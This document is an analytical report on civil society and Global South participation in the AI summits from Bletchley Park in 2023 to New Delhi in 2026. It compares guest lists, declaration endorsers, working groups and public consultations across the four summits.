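# Civil society and Global South participation in the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

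## How the summits choose their guests, and who was invited to Bletchley Park in 2023

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies, researchers and campaigners discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Meetings followed in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 and in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host a fifth in Geneva in 2027.

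Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that the summit series has no governing framework, central secretariat or coordinating body. Each host therefore decides whom to invite, and a government or rights group that is left out has no rule to appeal to. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, call this "host-driven selection" and compare it with three alternatives: membership by fixed criteria, a core group plus the host's guests, and a meeting open to every country. In an update of the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found the agendas host-driven and the secretariat ad hoc. Hosts have taken different approaches. The guest list for Seoul was shorter than the one for Bletchley Park, while France consulted the public before the Paris summit.

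Civil society means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, trade unions and charities. Summit hosts tend to include universities, which inflates the civil society count, so universities need a separate count. The Global South means the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and developing Asia. Sources disagree about whether it includes China, Singapore and the Gulf states, so these also need a separate count. Many advocates, including Hickok and her co-authors, prefer the term Global Majority for roughly the same countries.

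Arguments about the summits often confuse four degrees of participation: attending, speaking at a session, setting the agenda, and endorsing the declaration. Setting the agenda means deciding which subjects the summit takes up and what its declaration says. Only governments can endorse, which means agreeing to be named under the declaration. The declaration is not binding, and a government's endorsement does not prove that its minister attended. Hosts that want to show their summit was inclusive usually count attendance and endorsements, while critics more often focus on the agenda. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups get more and more invitations to speak but still have almost no influence over the agenda or the decisions.

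### The Bletchley Park list, counted

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a set of guidance pages, lists the governments and organisations that had confirmed attendance by 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened. Excluding the host, the list has 120 entries: 46 under "academia and civil society", 40 companies and related bodies, 27 governments and 7 multilateral organisations.

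The document lists expected guests and gives no personal names. When a parliamentary question in November 2023 asked for both the invitation list and the attendance list, the technology minister Saqib Bhatti, in UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), pointed to it as the list of organisations that attended. Two months later, in UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024), he described it more exactly as a list of those who had confirmed beforehand, and promised a more detailed list "in due course". The document therefore cannot show who declined, who was never invited, or how many people each organisation sent.

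British officials listed 46 entries under "academia and civil society" without sorting them further, so any breakdown involves some judgement. Twenty are universities, parts of universities or learned academies. Three of these are from Oxford and two from Stanford, and the academies are the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sixteen are research institutes and think tanks, among them the RAND Corporation, the Carnegie Endowment, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Six, on a generous count, are advocacy groups: the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Future of Life Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and RealML.

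The last four entries fit none of these groups. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a British state funding body, Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker, the Partnership on AI has companies among its members, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights belongs to the African Union. About one entry in eight is a campaigning organisation. AI Now could be counted as a research institute, or the Ada Lovelace Institute as an advocate, without changing that share much.

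No trade union appears in the 120 entries. The two industry associations listed are techUK, which represents British technology firms, and the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI developers set up.

By region, the entries divide like this:

| Heading on the list | Entries | Africa | Latin America | Developing Asia | China, Singapore and the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
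| Companies and related bodies | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Governments | 27 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

Ten of the 120 entries come from the Global South, and seven of those are governments. The two under "academia and civil society" are the African Commission, an intergovernmental body based in Banjul in the Gambia, and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. The list therefore includes no advocacy group from Africa, Latin America or developing Asia. The only African entry among the companies is Rise Networks of Nigeria, which later published its lessons from the summit for African policy as *Guardrails, Sandboxes, and AI Safety*.

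Counting organisations by headquarters misses some expertise on the Global South. Chinasa Okolo, who attended from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote her doctorate on how AI affects people in the Global South, especially in Africa and India. She mentioned it in the Brookings Institution's *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), a public conversation with the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, eleven days after the summit closed. A Washington institution could therefore bring useful expertise about the Global South to the summit, but this does not give a seat to an organisation accountable to people in Lagos or Manila.

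### Guests, speakers and endorsers

The African governments on the list are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Brazil is the only one from Latin America. India, Indonesia and the Philippines are listed from developing Asia. China, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also on the list but are counted separately. The other Asian governments are Japan, South Korea, Israel and Türkiye. South Africa, Mexico and Argentina, all members of the G20 group of large economies, are not on the list, but it is unknown whether they were invited.

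The governments that endorsed the summit's declaration are nearly the same as those on the guest list. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. These include Chile, which is not on the guest list. New Zealand is on the guest list but was not among the original endorsers.

The UK listed the names under the declaration as "the countries represented", which suggests that someone from Chile was there. Chile may have confirmed late or sent its endorsement from Santiago, either of which would explain the gap. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, and the UK noted this at the foot of the page, which it last updated in February 2025. The total is therefore 28 countries, or 29 with New Zealand.

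The UK government told Parliament that the 28 countries endorsing the Bletchley Declaration represented a majority of the world's population and economy. The population claim is correct, but China and India, which hold about a third of humanity, account for much of that majority. The endorsers include three of Africa's 54 states and two of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* opens with the point about Africa.

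African ministers spoke at the summit. Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, called AI a historic opportunity for global development and asked for it to be safe, ethical and inclusive, according to the Nigerian technology publication Condia. When Okolo asked her at Brookings about the Global South, Donelan cited Rwanda's presence and said she had also talked to African participants outside the sessions. She also pointed to new money from Britain, Canada and the Gates Foundation for AI research at African universities.

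The UK government published the agenda on 16 October, with the subjects of all eight roundtables already fixed. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the government's record of the first day, lists the chairs. Four were ministers or officials, two from the UK and one each from Canada and Singapore. The other four came from bodies on the "academia and civil society" list: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Stanford, the Partnership on AI and the Carnegie Endowment. None of the eight came from an African or Latin American government or institution.

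On the second day, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met a smaller invited group while Donelan met her foreign counterparts. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement recording the outcome of the leaders' session, names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. Singapore is the closest that group has to a Global South country, and neither India nor China is in it. The statement mentions developing countries only as future partners, which the participants would look to help with testing "as appropriate".

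The declaration contains language that poorer countries commonly ask for, on bridging the digital divide and building capacity in developing countries. Brazil, India or the African delegations may well have had some hand in the drafting, but a host that wanted their endorsement could equally have added this language unasked.

### The case for a small meeting

In its introduction to the summit, the UK government said that meeting the summit's objectives required a "small and focused discussion" of around 100 participants. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reported that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, posting on X, cited the size of the venue and the wish for a tight agenda. Only companies building the most powerful models would attend, and he presented this as a way of scrutinising them, not of helping them shut out competitors.

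The argument for focus has some force, because the organisers had about ten weeks and wanted the United States and China to endorse one text, which both did. But the organisers did not keep strictly to their limit on attendance. Donelan later spoke of more than 150 representatives, and Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* also put attendance at about 150. They did not keep to the rule about companies either. The list includes Helsing, a defence firm, Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, and Salesforce, which sells business software, and Donelan told Brookings with some pride that a few of the firms present had only about five employees. Given this flexibility, the organisers could also have invited a trade union.

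For those not invited, the UK government offered what it called the "road to the summit". In its summary, the government counted 24 events, held with partners that included the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, and said their purpose was to hear the widest range of "domestic voices". Donelan told Brookings afterwards that the roundtables had been global, and the summary mentions talks with foreign governments and multilateral organisations. But for a rights group in Nairobi or São Paulo, the main advertised way to take part was a question-and-answer session on X or LinkedIn, which anyone in the world could join.

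The government had promised that the four official events would "feed directly into the summit planning", but officials invited outside views only after they had published the summit's five objectives. Two of the four events, at techUK on 17 October and at the Royal Society on 25 October, took place after the government had published the programme too. The events could still inform what ministers said at the summit, and the government's summary records participants' worries about bias, disinformation and jobs, but participants were commenting on an agenda that others had set. In July, the Labour MP Darren Jones had asked what consultation with civil society there had been on the summit. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), pointed to a consultation on Britain's own plans for regulating AI.

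### The complaint about seats and the complaint about subjects

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling it a "missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. Cantwell-Corn's announcement, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, names 18 of the signing organisations, including the main American, European and international trade union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Access Now and Consumers International.

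The signatories made two complaints, and a host could address one without addressing the other. They said the organisers had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most, and had involved civil society in a "selective and limited" way. They also said the summit focused on speculative dangers from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms and living under biometric surveillance.

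The guest list supports most of the complaint about seats. It included only two of the 18 organisations in the announcement, Mozilla and AI Now. Kate Bell of the TUC said that working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table", and the list included no unions. Academia and civil society formed the largest block of guests, with 46 entries against 40 for industry, but only six of those 46 were not universities, institutes or funders.

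The signatories' phrase "closed door event" was also partly accurate. The organisers kept reporters out of the roundtables, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* noted, though they streamed the keynote speeches and the chairs' reports. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister and one of those invited, shared the complaint about seats. She told reporters that future summits should have more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people", and more voices from the Global South.

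The UK's introduction to the summit limited it mainly to two categories of risk: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It said that misinformation, bias and job losses mattered but belonged in existing forums such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima process. Although this division of labour is reasonable on paper, it sent the harms that campaigners cared about most to bodies where most of the Global South has no seat, since the Hiroshima process belongs to the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, argues that the agenda worsened the summit's limits on inclusion. It is more forgiving of the technology companies' influence, because no set of rules is likely to work without their support.

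The summit did address some present harms. One of the eight roundtables dealt with bias, election disruption, crime and global inequality, and its chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, reported that known frontier systems already threatened democracy and civil rights. The declaration also mentions housing, employment and bias, but its agenda for what governments will do next covers only frontier risk.

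The organisers also invited people who disliked the summit's subject and had not chosen it. The guest list included both groups known for their work on catastrophic risk, such as the Centre for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center, and groups that work on harms AI already does, such as the Algorithmic Justice League and AI Now.

During the summit, some of the civil society participants issued a joint statement. Scientific American attributed it to 11 organisations, but the text in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* has 12 signatories, seven organisations and five individuals, including Okolo and Schaake. The signatories asked governments to enforce existing laws first, require independent testing, and stop relying on voluntary measures by companies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks,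 also signed, so the split between those focused on present harms and those focused on future ones was less sharp than that week's press coverage suggested. The signatories acknowledged that, as a "limited few", they could not speak for the communities that AI affects, and they asked for more voices from outside the Global North.

Civil society had some presence on the summit's second day, despite an earlier warning, carried in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), that it would have none. Amba Kak, the executive director of AI Now, addressed government leaders and company executives that day. She spoke about the concentration of data, computing power and capital in a handful of firms, a topic that appeared on no programme. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she called herself one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room" and hoped the summits in Korea and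 France would include a broader group. The *Safety Testing* statement issued the same day lists governments and companies as the participants and mentions no civil society body.

People without an invitation organised the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London and elsewhere in the UK from 30 October to 3 November, to widen the discussion beyond frontier safety. It was separate from the summit, although three of the organisations that edited its report, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Faculty and Responsible AI UK, were on the official guest list.

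Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) describes a small experiment within the Fringe. The Sortition Foundation was to pick 12 members of the public by lot to attend Fringe events, question experts and agree on recommendations. A later account by Connected by Data's director gives the number as 11. The panel asked for a system of AI governance in the UK that gives citizens a central role. It presented its findings on the afternoon of 3 November, two days after governments had released the declaration and a day after the delegates had left.

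That director, Jeni Tennison, called Bletchley Park "undoubtedly an exclusive affair" in the Deccan Herald in 2026, after three more summits. She also judged that it had come closer than any other summit in the series to securing concrete commitments from governments and to bringing AI's promoters face to face with their critics. She saw the influence of the few civil society guests in the chair's summary of the discussions. The roundtable reports offer some evidence of that influence. The report from the science session contains a warning about concentration of power and a call for geographical and linguistic inclusion, which is close to what Kak and the other civil society guests were saying.

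## Seoul 2024 and Paris 2025: from a short guest list to a public consultation

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and billed it as a "mini summit". On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired an online meeting of leaders, where a few AI companies reported what they had done about safety since Bletchley Park. On the second day, ministers met in person in Seoul, with guests from companies, universities and civil society. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Korean foreign ministry ran a separate conference, the AI Global Forum, in the same place that day with mostly the same people.

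### Who was in Seoul, and who endorsed

The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has 50 entries, compared with 120 for Bletchley Park. It names 20 governments (counting both hosts), 3 multilateral organisations, 9 bodies under "academia and civil society", and 18 companies and related bodies. Only three of the 50 entries come from the Global South, the governments of Rwanda, India and the Philippines. The list also includes China, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but no Latin American government.

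Civil society lost the most places, falling from 46 entries to 9, and companies now outnumbered it two to one. Three of the nine are the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two Korean universities, and another three are research institutes or think tanks: Mila in Montreal, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Carnegie Endowment. The other three are the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. None of the nine is from Africa, Latin America or developing Asia, and the list again includes no trade union. AI Now, whose executive director had asked at Bletchley Park for a broader group in Korea, is also absent.

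The summit produced two political texts, and Global South governments endorsed only the second. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. On the first day, leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the United States and the European Union endorsed the Seoul Declaration. On the second day, ministers endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on behalf of 27 countries and the EU, including eight countries from the Global South: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile, Mexico, India, Indonesia and the Philippines.

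Five of the eight (Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria) are missing from the participants list. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) names 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' sessions, and none of the five is among them. The UK government's programme had promised 30 countries there. The five probably endorsed from their capitals, or sent someone too junior for either ministry to list. Israel, the Netherlands and New Zealand also endorsed the statement but appear in neither record, so this was not limited to poorer countries. China attended without endorsing. Brazil, which had gone to Bletchley Park and endorsed its declaration, is on neither the participants list nor the statement.

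Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria may not have been excluded from Seoul. CSIS reported that the organisers worked from the Bletchley Park invitation list. If so, all four were invited, and their absence may have more to do with the need for a second long trip in six months, to a meeting that its own hosts described as minor. Counting the ministers' endorsements as attendance gives eight Global South governments in Seoul, but the records show three.

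Inclusivity became a declared aim of the series at this smaller summit. Yoon said in his opening speech that he was widening the discussion to innovation and inclusivity, and the leaders put both beside safety in their declaration. They also promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance. The ministers used the word mostly to mean a fair share of the benefits: digital literacy, joint research with developing countries, and attention to languages and cultures in building AI systems. They addressed participation in one sentence, promising to encourage developing countries to join "joint efforts and discussions".

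The timetable also left India, the Philippines and Rwanda out of the discussion of inclusivity, which by the ministers' own account took place on the first day, in the leaders' session. Singapore was again the closest thing to a Global South country there. The other three countries joined on the second day, for one session on safety and one on "sustainability and resilience". The second of these covered job losses, bias and disinformation, which campaigners had wanted on the Bletchley Park agenda. The British had given the size of the venue as one reason for the short guest list in 2023, but that reason did not apply to the leaders' session, which was held online.

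### How France and India prepared the Paris summit

France sought wider participation than Seoul had. In the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, calls it "unprecedented in its inclusiveness". France's case for inclusiveness started from a count of international AI initiatives, in which only seven countries, including France, took part in all the main ones and 119 took part in none.

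India co-chaired the Paris summit, a role no Global South government had held at the first two summits. It sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and co-chaired the group on global governance. The steering committee brought together representatives of some 40 countries and international institutions, with members from universities, business and civil society. It met five times and gave general guidance to the working groups, which were responsible for preparing the summit's outcomes. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives slightly different figures, with about 30 countries and institutions on the committee and more than 800 people in the working groups, compared with more than 700 in the press kit.

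The groups, each led by a French envoy, dealt with public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Their membership varied considerably. The group on trust, which took over the safety work of the first two summits, included about 50 civil society organisations, 30 companies and more than 20 states. The organisers also held five meetings for civil society, which more than 500 organisations attended. Participation was far broader than in Seoul, where the list had nine names, and it came while contributions could still affect the result.

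It is harder to establish how much the groups decided. The governance group is the best documented, because its co-chairs, Abhishek Singh, an official at India's technology ministry, and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, reported on it. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group had 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations as members, and met over seven months. The members mapped the subjects that AI governance ought to cover, then reviewed existing initiatives using what the bodies running them had declared. The co-chairs decided not to publish the review, saying that they had neither the means nor the standing to check the declarations. They left it with the members, the international organisations concerned and the UN officials working on the same questions.

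That is a respectable reason, but it means outsiders can judge seven months of work only by a short summary from two government officials. Singh and Verdier acknowledged that discussion of how national rules might fit together had been "inconclusive". They also offered their own view that AI needs a designed system of governance, but admitted that the group had not properly debated it.

### The consultation, and how much of it reached the final statement

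The public consultation took place alongside the working groups. Five organisations, none based in the Global South, ran it in partnership with the summit: The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit; the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure; a technology policy centre at Sciences Po; the French Digital Council, which advises the government; and Make.org, a French company that runs online consultations.

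The Paris consultation had two parts. More than 10,000 members of the public took part in the citizens' consultation. The Future Society led the expert part, which had more than 200 participants from universities, non-profits, trade unions and scientific organisations on five continents. The experts answered practical questions about how to carry out proposals, coordinate the bodies involved and manage the transition. The number of continents doesn't show how well each region was represented, since a handful of contributors from Lagos and São Paulo would be enough to count Africa and South America. People who volunteer their views on AI are also not a representative sample of the public, in France or anywhere else, so the consultation should be judged as a way of collecting proposals.

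The organisers drew five priorities from the answers. On the whole, participants favoured using AI only where its value was clear and the risks were manageable. The table compares their main proposals with the statement that governments endorsed at the end of the summit.

| Priority | What participants proposed | What the Paris statement contains |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | International scientific cooperation on AI risks; new mechanisms for civil society and the Global South to take part | Support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue that the UN had already agreed on; recognition of the need for inclusive dialogue |
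| Standards for safe AI | A report card on companies' commitments; clear thresholds for oversight | A note of the voluntary commitments from earlier summits |
| Education and work | A global initiative on AI education; an international task force on disruption of the labour market | A network of observatories on AI and jobs |
| Environment | A public ranking of AI systems by energy efficiency; mandatory efficiency standards | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency |
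| Public interest | AI for healthcare, climate action and countering disinformation | A platform and incubator for public interest AI |

Every priority has some counterpart in the statement, but governments accepted only research, discussion and funding. The statement omits mandatory standards, thresholds and the report card, all of which would have put pressure on companies. The omission of thresholds is the most telling, because ministers in Seoul had already said that they would work with civil society to identify levels of severe risk, and that they hoped to have proposals ready before Paris.

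A match between a proposal and the statement does not show that one led to the other, either. In Transformer's *Leaked*, an article on the text of the statement, Nick Moës, The Future Society's executive director, welcomed the energy observatory and noted that it was in line with recommendations from the consultation. He also called for stronger international efforts against systemic risks. The French government wanted the platform for public interest AI regardless of the consultation, and the platform had its own working group of more than 200 people, which had been meeting since June 2024. The consultation may well have strengthened the case for both, but the proposals and the statement would match about as closely if France had asked people about things it was already planning.

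Governments settled the wording of the statement before the Paris summit opened on 10 February. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU member states began voting on the statement on 5 February and finished on the evening of 6 February, with every delegation in favour of endorsing it. A day later the Council circulated the text "to be adopted" in Paris, with a small change to the title. Changing the substance after that would probably have meant consulting all 27 member states again, so a campaigner speaking on a panel in the Grand Palais was in no position to alter it.

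### The endorsers of the Paris statement

The version of the statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission below the text. Its opening line refers to participants from over 100 countries, but that figure covers companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments, so it is not a count of the states represented.

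| Text | Countries | Africa | Latin America | Developing Asia | China, Singapore and the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Paris statement | 58 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The African endorsers in Paris were Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay endorsed from Latin America, and Cambodia, India, Indonesia and Thailand from developing Asia. Kazakhstan and Armenia also endorsed, and some classifications would include them in developing Asia. China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates form a separate group of endorsers. The Philippines endorsed at both earlier summits but not in Paris.

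The number of Global South endorsers almost doubled, from 8 of 27 in Seoul to 15 of 58 in Paris (17 with Kazakhstan and Armenia), but their share did not rise. Most of the overall growth was European, because only five EU members had endorsed the ministers' text in Seoul and all 27 endorsed the Paris statement. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to endorse it. The African Union Commission's endorsement adds some weight to Global South support, though it does not commit the union's individual members.

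Five Global South governments did more than join the list of 58 endorsers. Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were also among the nine founding members of the platform for public interest AI, which gave them a role in a funded project.

Civil society groups' names also appeared briefly under the statement. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), released by the Élysée, the French president's office, on 11 February, lists 15 bodies after the countries. They include the Center for Democracy and Technology, the European consumer organisation BEUC, the Partnership on AI, the company Hugging Face and ALAI, an association of internet companies in Latin America. This list looks like a hurried first version, because Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing. The Élysée's French text of the same date, *Déclaration sur une intelligence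 artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), includes Cambodia, lists Estonia once, and keeps only two of the 15 bodies, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Élysée gave no reason in either document. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that day that countries could still join, which would explain the addition of Cambodia but not the removal of the other 13 bodies.

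### More than consultation

Shortly before the summit, a group of campaigners and academics published a letter with 43 signatories. Fourteen are academics and several organisations appear twice, which leaves about 25 organisations. Two of these are from the Global South, Data Privacy Brasil and Nigeria's Paradigm Initiative, and most of the rest are European. Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance* presents the letter as the work of more than 40 civil society organisations, but *AI Governance* (Lenoir, Galissaire and Lucas, 2025) more accurately describes the group as "civil society actors, academics and experts". The letter's demands come from that report, written for the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, which initiated the letter.

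The signatories thought the consultation had proved the value of asking, but they objected that civil society rarely gets further than being consulted and usually does not hear from the organisers again until the decisions have been made. They wanted open and public procedures for choosing which groups take part, a duty on organisers to respond to contributions, and funding for groups that cannot afford to attend.

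The duty to respond is the most useful of the three. It would take little work, and a published reply to each main recommendation would show which ones the French government had adopted because of the consultation and why it had refused the others. Without those replies, readers have to compare two texts and guess. Lenoir and colleagues pointed to OECD guidelines on citizen participation as a model. They also conceded that hosts face thousands of requests and doubts about whether the organisations that apply represent anyone. Renaissance Numérique published the report on 6 February, the day EU governments finished approving the statement, which contains none of the three measures.

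The complaint about access was more familiar. The first day in the Grand Palais was a forum with speakers from governments, business, research and civil society. On the second, heads of state met in plenary with selected guests. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* reports that the digital rights group attended the main summit along with some partners, particularly from the EU, but that the organisers invited few civil society organisations, "especially those representing the global majority". In its view, they gave the platform to technology companies instead. This is decent evidence because Access Now was there, though it gave no numbers.

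Creative Commons' *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society’s (Possible) Impact* is a more positive account from another invited group, the American non-profit behind the open copyright licences. Creative Commons had official participant status and a place on a panel about international governance. It welcomed the variety of civil society voices on panels and in workshops, and had heard from other organisations that the tone was very different from that of the British and Korean summits. But it noted that civil society did not "hold the pen" on the declaration and was not in the room with the leaders who negotiated it. The two accounts are broadly consistent. There were more campaigners than before, they were disproportionately European and American, and they had speaking slots.

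Many others spent the week at side events, with more than 100 on the closing day alone. Some gave the Global South the attention that the main programme did not. One contributor to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* had helped host an official side event on what Global Majority countries were doing to make AI safe and responsible. The Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* says that Malaysia co-chaired official side events with Australia, but Malaysia is not among the summit statement's endorsers. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says that industry and investors seemed to be at one summit and everybody else at another, which it describes as "very lively".

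CSIS also found extreme disappointment among organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley Park. These organisations worried about loss of control over frontier AI, but leaders in Paris talked about investment and speed. Access Now, which wanted human rights at the centre, made much the same complaint that innovation was crowding out discussion of risk.

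## New Delhi 2026: India's case for Global South inclusion, and the governments that took part

India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted its own in New Delhi a year later, in February 2026. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), an Indian government briefing published eight days before the opening, presented the event as the first global AI summit in the Global South. India wanted to shift the focus from the dangers of the most capable systems, where the first two summits had started, to "impact", meaning what AI does for farming, health, schooling and work, including in countries that will mostly use systems built elsewhere.

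Officials organised the programme under three "sutras", or guiding principles (People, Planet and Progress), and seven "chakras", or wheels, each with its own working group. Most of the case for poorer countries came under the chakra on "democratising AI resources". Its premise is that computing power, data and infrastructure are unevenly distributed, so many countries cannot adapt AI to their own needs without wider access. India offered its own practice as a model. Its public portal gives access to more than 38,000 of the specialised chips that run AI for under 100 rupees an hour, less than half the world price cited by the government. Most of the briefing describes domestic programmes like this one, which other governments could copy only if they could afford the chips.

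ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, also sees the talk of democratisation as a hedge against rules written mainly by rich countries and a signal that governing AI should not come to mean restricting it. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) are more admiring in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. They argue that India proved a Global South country can set the terms of a major international conversation about technology and win broad agreement on them.

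### What the working groups produced

Governments contributed mainly through the seven working groups. India chaired all of them, alongside co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA, a digital policy organisation based in Kampala, points out that Rwanda co-chaired the group on human capital, which dealt with skills and jobs. This gave Rwanda a real share in preparing the results, whereas no African government had chaired even a roundtable at Bletchley Park.

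The Indian government said more than 100 countries "engaged" through the groups, which could mean anything from drafting a document to joining one call. Far fewer put their names to the products. The table lists the counts from *From Dialogue to Deployment* (Kulkarni, 2026), a supportive article in the nationalist magazine Organiser, alongside the words that governments used for each product in the summit's declaration.

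| Working group | Main product | Countries and organisations endorsing it | Wording in the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 22 (25 in Singh and colleagues) | "take note of" |
| Economic development and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for sharing successful uses | No count given | "take note of" |
| Safe and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons; Guidance Note on AI Governance | 22 for the guidance note | "recognize the development of" |
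| Science | Network of AI for Science Institutions | No count given | "take note of" |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | No count given | "take note of" an unnamed platform |
| Human capital | Principles for skilling and reskilling; a workforce playbook | 24 for the principles | "take note of" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI | 22 | "would guide us" |

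Diplomats "take note of" a document to acknowledge it without approving it. The charter is the best test of India's case because it deals with access to the foundations of AI. At most 25 countries and organisations endorsed it. The table supports Marília Maciel's argument, summarised in Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, that many of India's priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives instead of strong political commitments.

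Governments had settled the declaration's wording before leaders spoke in New Delhi on 19 February. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, matches the final text almost word for word. The later changes corrected grammar and spelling and added the endorsers' names. Since the draft was a revision, some governments had presumably commented on an earlier one. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration, widely expected on the Friday, came out late on the Saturday. The wording had barely changed, so India was probably waiting for endorsements.

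### The endorsers, counted

Published totals of the declaration's endorsers differ, mainly because governments kept joining and some writers counted organisations as countries. On 21 February there were 88. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) correctly divided these into 86 countries and two organisations, the European Union and IFAD (the United Nations fund for agricultural development). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) adds Colombia and has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and IFAD. One of the Carnegie India essays gives 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

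| Region | Countries endorsing in Paris | Countries endorsing in New Delhi | Foreign leaders due in New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Developing Asia | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Armenia and Central Asia | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| China, Singapore and the Gulf | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| All others | 38 | 44 | 11 |
| Total | 58 | 90 | 20 |

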